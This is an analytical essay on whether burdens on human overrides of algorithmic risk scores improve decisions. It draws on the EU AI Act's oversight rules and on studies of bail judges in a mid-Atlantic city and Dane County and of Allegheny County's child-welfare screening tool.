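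Article 14 does not limit how burdensome an override may be. An agency could require a page of reasons or a supervisor's approval, and officials would still have the power to override. A lawyer could argue that a heavy enough burden makes the oversight ineffective and so breaches the article's general requirement. That argument would be easier to make if the provider had built the burden into the software, since Article 14 is mainly about design. If the burden came from an agency's internal rule, the question would probably be whether officials have enough authority and support under Article 26.

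The article places one specific burden on following the system. If software for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition, produces a match, at least two competent people must separately confirm it before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum on the ground that it is disproportionate. The Act has no similar requirement for ordinary risk scores.

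These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but an amending law that entered into force on July 27, 2026, postponed them. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) gives the new dates as December 2, 2027, for stand-alone systems in areas such as policing and migration, and August 2, 2028, for AI built into regulated products. Neither date affects the Home Office's use of its tool in the UK, which is outside the EU. A similar tool inside the EU might also fall outside the Act, because the Act's definition of AI excludes software that only carries out rules people wrote, and the Home Office describes its tool as rules-based.

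## Whether fewer overrides mean better decisions

An override burden can reduce overrides and still make decisions worse. Some overrides correct a mistake in the score, while others replace a sound recommendation with a mistake. A burden discourages both, so whether decisions improve depends on which overrides officials give up.

### Which overrides a burden removes

In an invented example, officials override a tool's recommendations 100 times in a year, 40 times correctly and 60 times wrongly. Three different burdens could each halve the number of overrides.

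| Burden | Correct overrides left | Wrong overrides left | Mistakes in the 100 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 60 | 60 |
| Removes half at random | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Removes mostly weak overrides | 35 | 15 | 20 |
| Removes mostly overrides that are hard to explain | 10 | 40 | 70 |
| Bans overrides | 0 | 0 | 40 |

The last column counts wrong overrides plus wrong recommendations that officials followed. The random burden helps a little, because these officials' overrides were wrong more often than right, but a ban on overrides would help more. Only the burden that removes mostly weak overrides does better than a ban. A duty to give reasons could work that way, or it could remove good overrides that are hard to explain.

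The effect of the random burden also depends on how many overrides were correct to begin with and how much harm each mistake does. If 60 of the 100 overrides had been correct, removing half at random would have raised the number of mistakes from 40 to 50. If instead 40 are correct, as in the original example, and each prevents a harm of 2 while each of the 60 wrong ones causes a harm of 1, the overrides prevent 80 units of harm and cause 60. Removing half at random then cuts the net benefit from 20 to 10.

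New York's order that police officers hand in written explanations for street stops seems to have removed mostly weak stops. Nobody seems to have measured whether requiring explanations for overrides of a risk score would likewise remove mostly weak overrides. Researchers have instead studied how good officials' overrides are under existing burdens.

### Bail judges and the algorithm at the same release rate

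*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers 62 bail judges and 37,855 cases in a large mid-Atlantic city. The city's tool recommended detention only for people with the highest score for new criminal activity, about 16 percent of cases. Judges could override it for any reason, and did so in 54 percent of the cases where it recommended detention and 12 percent of those where it recommended release.

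A judge might override the tool because she is more lenient than its designers, or because she assesses defendants' risk differently. Angelova and colleagues isolate the second reason by comparing each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, the algorithm's 80 are those with the lowest scores. A judge who differs from the designers only in leniency would release the same 80. If more of her 80 miss court or get arrested than the algorithm's 80 would have, she is worse than the algorithm at predicting misconduct.

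The algorithm's 80 include some people the judge detained, and nobody saw how they would have behaved if released. The court's rota helps with this because it assigns cases to judges almost at random among people arrested at the same time and place. The judges therefore see similar people at each score, but they release different shares of them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that judges who release 80 percent of people below some cut-off score see misconduct among 14 percent of those they release, and judges who release 90 percent see it among 16 percent. Extending this trend in a straight line to a release rate of 100 percent gives 18 percent, which estimates the misconduct rate if the algorithm released everyone below the cut-off.

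Angelova and colleagues repeat this for many cut-offs to get a figure to compare with each judge's record. The method assumes the line continues beyond the data, but 83 percent of defendants were released before trial, so the line usually doesn't have to extend far. Without the random assignment, the data would be compatible with anywhere from 0 to 98 percent of judges doing worse than the algorithm.

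With it, they estimate that about 90 percent of judges did worse and 10 percent did better. Nearly 70 percent would have seen less misconduct if they had chosen their overrides at random. On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15 percent. The later version that Angelova and colleagues published in the *Review of Economic Studies* also gives the 90 percent figure.

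### What the better judges seem to know

The better and worse judges overrode the tool about equally often, at similar scores and for similar defendants, so a court couldn't tell them apart by their override rates. They seem to have differed in how they used information that the score left out. The report judges saw included details of the charge, the defendant's address and sometimes a pretrial officer's warning, for example that the defendant had threatened a victim. The worse judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little, and too little to the officers' warnings, which predict a lot.

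In a survey, the worse judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race when deciding whether to set money bail, while the better judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources. The better judges also ordered treatment or counseling more often and money bail less often. Decisions became harsher after an unrelated defendant was arrested for a violent crime, mainly among the worse judges.

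Angelova and colleagues also trained a model to imitate the judges' decisions using only the information available to the tool. The better judges outperformed this model, so their extra information probably helped. The model outperformed the worse judges, which suggests that these judges were adding noise.

In this city, a burden that discouraged all overrides equally would probably reduce misconduct, but it would also restrain the few judges whose overrides help. Exempting those judges would be difficult because they resemble their colleagues in demographics, politics and experience, although fewer of them had worked in law enforcement. The data also include only about 600 cases per judge, and Angelova and colleagues consider most of their estimates for individual judges too imprecise to use.

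The city's judges usually decided from the written report before the hearing, without speaking to the defendant. Judges who hear evidence and argument might have more to add to a score. The study also counts people who couldn't pay bail as detained and people who paid as released, so some of the apparent errors may reflect who had money. The worse judges did particularly badly among people released on money bail. A burden on setting money bail might therefore improve decisions more than a burden on overrides in general.

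### Wrong scores at a child-welfare hotline

Call workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016 they have seen a score from 1 to 20, which a tool calculates from county records. The score reflects the chance that a child will be placed outside the home or that someone will report the family again. If any child's placement score is 18 or more, the tool labels the case a "mandatory screen-in". Despite the name, a worker can decline to investigate with a supervisor's approval. Workers need no approval to investigate a family with a low score, so the override burden applies only to decisions not to investigate.

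For a time, a software fault caused some scores to be calculated from wrong information, often zeros for events that were in a family's records. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores workers saw with the scores they should have seen.

Workers followed wrong scores less often, but still followed many of them. They investigated 66 percent of the families that the tool labeled mandatory, and 57 percent of those it labeled mandatory by mistake. Some of the 57 percent probably warranted an investigation anyway, because the fault usually changed a score only slightly, and a family that should have scored 17 is not low risk.

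The difference was larger when the fault made a score too low. Among families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, call workers investigated almost 60 percent of those whose correct score was higher and about 30 percent of the rest. After investigating, social workers opened a case for more than half of the families whose scores were too low, compared with 15 percent of the others. This suggests the call workers had identified families with real problems and not merely agreed with the corrected score.

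The call workers may not have noticed that anything was wrong with the tool. They heard the call and could look up the family's full records, which are also the source of the corrected score. A worker who relied partly on those records would tend to agree with the corrected score even while believing the displayed one. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that these workers had also learned the job before the tool existed. Newer workers might be less able to manage without it.

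The study can't show how much the approval rule mattered. The share of families investigated, among those who would qualify as mandatory by the corrected score, rose from 58 to 71 percent after the tool arrived, but the score, the label and the rule were all introduced together. Comparing families with placement scores of 17 and 18 would come closer to isolating the effect of the label and the rule.

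Still, needing a supervisor's approval didn't stop overrides in Allegheny County, where workers declined to investigate a third of the families labeled mandatory. ICE's officers also had to satisfy a supervisor, but they almost never overrode detention recommendations. One possible reason for the difference is that Allegheny County investigates as many reports as its resources allow, about 45 percent both before and after the tool was introduced. Every investigation takes staff time, so supervisors there have a practical reason to approve some overrides.

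### A randomized trial with one judge

In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers randomized whether a bail judge saw the Public Safety Assessment. Clerks gave the judge a printout of the scores, the recommendation and the facts behind them only when the case number ended in an even digit. The judge was free to ignore the recommendation. He or she could impose cash bail or a signature bond, which releases someone on a signed promise to return.

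*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) analyzed 1,891 cases from the trial's first year. The judge gave signature bonds to 705 of 943 people without the printout and 705 of 948 with it. Weak evidence suggests that the printout made the judge more lenient towards women and stricter towards higher-risk men, effects that would partly cancel out in the total.

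Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) found in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* that the printout changed some decisions. Readers can use their counts to compare how often the judge departed from recommendations that were shown and from those that stayed hidden.

| Recommendation | Judge departed from it when hidden | Judge departed from it when shown |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 15% | 11% |
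| Cash bail | 57% | 48% |
| Either | 30% | 24% |

An ordinary court would have only the figures in the last column. The middle column shows that the judge would have departed from even more of the cash bail recommendations without the printout. The overall difference of 5.6 percentage points is unlikely to be chance (its standard error is 2.0). The review *Man and machine* reports that judges followed 70 percent of the recommendations they saw. In these counts, that figure matches the rate without a printout, and the rate with one was about 75 percent.

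Agreeing more often with the tool didn't make the judge measurably more accurate. Ben-Michael and colleagues count two kinds of mistake. One is a signature bond for someone who then misses court or commits a crime. The other is needless cash bail, meaning cash bail for someone who would have behaved on a signature bond. Nobody can observe the second kind directly, but randomization makes it possible to estimate how it changed. Both groups should contain about the same share of people who would misbehave on a signature bond, so if fewer people in one group do so, the judge must have given cash bail to more of them. Therefore

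*change in needless cash bail = change in all cash bail + change in misconduct on signature bonds*

In Imai and colleagues' data, people who got a signature bond and then committed a new crime made up 22.4 percent of cases without the printout and 21.3 percent with it, a fall of 1.1 points. Cash bail rose by 0.4 points, so needless cash bail fell by about 0.7 points. Changes this small could easily be due to chance. Using a slightly updated version of the data, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in either kind of mistake for missed court dates, new crimes or violent crimes.

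### The judge against the recommendations

Always following the recommendations would have led to more needless cash bail than letting the judge decide without them. The recommendations were for cash bail in 36 percent of cases, while the judge set it in 25 percent when deciding without the printout.

Whether that makes the judge better than the recommendations depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. For missed court dates, Ben-Michael and colleagues find that the data clearly favor the judge if needless cash bail is at least 1.63 times as bad as wrongly giving a signature bond to someone who then misses court. For violent crimes, the ratio only has to be 0.35, so the data clearly favor the judge even if wrongly releasing someone who commits a violent crime is almost three times as bad as needless cash bail. At lower ratios, the data don't clearly favor either. They don't clearly favor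 the recommendations at any ratio tested, from 0.01 to 100.

Imai and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with a different method that relies on stronger assumptions. They estimate that 67 percent of defendants would come to court on a signature bond and 20 percent would miss court even with a large cash bail. That leaves about 13 percent whose attendance depends on the judge's choice. Because cash bail improves attendance for so few people, the judge's decisions are better than the recommendations unless misconduct is much worse than needless harshness.

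These results cover one judge and about 40 percent of the cases the trial enrolled, and Ben-Michael and colleagues call their analysis an illustration of their method. They also tried Llama 3, an older language model, in place of the Public Safety Assessment, and found that following its recommendations would also have led to more needless cash bail than the judge's decisions did.

Raji and Liu (2025) argue in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* that the trial's design could hide an effect. A judge who sees a score in only half of cases may ignore it to treat everyone consistently. If a judge started following the tool only after seeing it in more than 60 percent of cases, for instance, this trial would find no effect, while full adoption might have a large one. Raji and Liu also suggest that judges may respond less after seeing many high scores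 or many wrong predictions. These are models of how a judge might behave, and nobody has shown that the Dane County judge behaved this way.

### Why the two bail studies favor different sides

Most judges in the mid-Atlantic city did worse than the algorithm, but the Dane County judge did better than the recommendations. One explanation is that the studies tested different things. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate fixed, so they tested how well the score ranked people. The Dane County comparison also tested the policy that turned scores into recommendations, which was much stricter than the judge. A score can rank people better than a judge does even if the recommendations based on it are too harsh.

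The Dane County judge may also have been a good one, like the best tenth of judges in the other city. This judge also had more information, including a police officer's sworn account and sometimes details from lawyers about the defendant's family and job. The two places used different tools, too. In any case, a state can't conclude from one city's results that overrides of its own tool are mostly mistakes.

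### Matching the burden to the case

An override does more good than harm, on average, if

*share correct × harm prevented > share wrong × harm caused*

The share of overrides that must be correct therefore depends on their direction and on which mistake is worse.

| Override | Share that must be correct if wrongful release is three times as bad as wrongful detention | Share that must be correct if wrongful detention is twice as bad as wrongful release |
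|---|---|---|
| Detaining against a release recommendation | 25% | 67% |
| Releasing against a detention recommendation | 75% | 33% |

A burden makes most sense for overrides that fall short of the required share. Someone who thinks wrongful release is much worse than wrongful detention should therefore put the heavier burden on releasing people against advice, and someone who thinks wrongful detention is worse should put it on detaining them against advice.

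The reliability of the score also matters. If a tool's release recommendations are right 95 percent of the time, an official who overrides them at random will be correct only 5 percent of the time, and needs very good information to reach even the 25 percent in the table. If its detention recommendations are right 60 percent of the time, overriding at random is correct 40 percent of the time, which exceeds the 33 percent required when wrongful detention is twice as bad as wrongful release. A single burden for both kinds of recommendation would discourage many useful overrides.

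Faults like Allegheny County's are a reason to let officials override the tool without further approval when they can show that it used wrong or missing information. In the New Jersey case, an official could also point to the juvenile record left out of the defendant's scores. The Allegheny tool already shows no score for about 7.5 percent of reports because it has too little information. An agency could also show a score but drop the override burden when the score is based on little information.

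Ben-Michael and colleagues also used the Dane County data to estimate when a judge should follow the recommendation. With new crimes as the outcome, they estimated that a judge should do so only when both risk scores were fairly high and the tool had flagged a risk of violence. Showing the recommendation only in those cases would reduce mistakes by about 1 percentage point compared with never showing it. On this evidence, there would be little reason to place a burden on overrides in ordinary cases, where it could add to the excessive adherence that McLaughlin and Spiess describe in theory.

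Legislatures rarely have such detailed evidence. *Man and machine* cites a review in which pretrial tools scored a person who would go on to misbehave higher than one who would not between 64 and 73 percent of the time. That is better than chance, but it doesn't show whether a particular recommendation is right often enough to justify a burden on overriding it. Few studies check whether people with a predicted risk of 10 percent misbehave 10 percent of the time. Of 11 studies that compared racial and ethnic groups, three found that the tools predicted less well for defendants of color. A lighter burden for those defendants might not help them, since Kentucky's judges, when free to override release recommendations, did so more often for Black defendants.

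### When a legislature and a judge disagree about which error is worse

If a legislature is more concerned about wrongful detention than a judge is, they can disagree about whether the same override was a mistake or a good decision. Asking whether overrides improve decisions may then seem pointless.

Both should still agree on part of the question. Suppose 20 of 100 defendants would misbehave if released. A judge releases 80 people, of whom 16 misbehave, so only 4 of the 20 people detained would have misbehaved and the other 16 are detained needlessly. An algorithm also releases 80, but only 13 misbehave, so it detains 13 people needlessly. The algorithm makes fewer mistakes of both kinds, so its decisions are better however one weighs the two. Angelova and colleagues' comparison works this way because they hold the release rate fixed.

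The argument assumes that judges care about the same kinds of misconduct that the test measures. A judge who worries only about violence might look unskilled because she ignores missed court dates. Angelova and colleagues found similar results when they analyzed missed court dates, new crimes and violent crimes separately, and when they weighted them by social cost. The law in the city they studied also barred judges from considering anything except the risk of misconduct. The same test would be less fair at sentencing, where a judge may properly show mercy to a young defendant who has a high chance of reoffending.

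When the judge and the tool release different numbers of people, which decisions are better can depend on how heavily each kind of error is weighted. Researchers can then report the weights under which each set of decisions is better, as in Dane County. For violent crimes there, a legislature and a judge could disagree considerably about the weights and still both prefer the judge's decisions, as long as neither thought wrongful release was more than about three times as bad as needless cash bail.

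Outside that range, somebody has to choose the weights. If the legislature has lawfully chosen them, a judge who overrides a recommendation because she prefers different weights is disagreeing with the legislature's policy, not making a prediction error. A burden on such overrides enforces that policy and can be no better than the policy is. The case for a burden is weaker when a judge overrides because she knows something about the defendant that the score leaves out.

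Courts could have judges state on a form which kind of override they are making, although some would give whichever reason was easier to defend. Courts could partly check the answers against each judge's record, because a judge who disagreed only about the weights would still release people roughly in the order of their scores.

### What researchers have yet to test

*Man and machine* concludes that risk tools have so far had at most modest effects on decisions about bail and sentencing. It finds no evidence that judges rely on them too much, and only limited evidence on when overrides help. It cites an earlier review that combined 22 studies and found small reductions in incarceration, but more than half of those studies had a serious risk of bias.

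The review's conclusion doesn't show that override burdens have little effect, because the judge in the Dane County trial, which the review treats as the first field trial of its kind, could freely ignore the recommendation. In Kentucky, by contrast, the release recommendation had the force of law, and release without money bail rose sharply.

An experiment testing a duty to give reasons would have to assign the duty by judge rather than by case, because cases can influence one another, as Raji and Liu describe. To compare the quality of overrides as well as their number, the experiment would also have to assign defendants to judges randomly and include enough judges that a single unusually good one couldn't determine the result.
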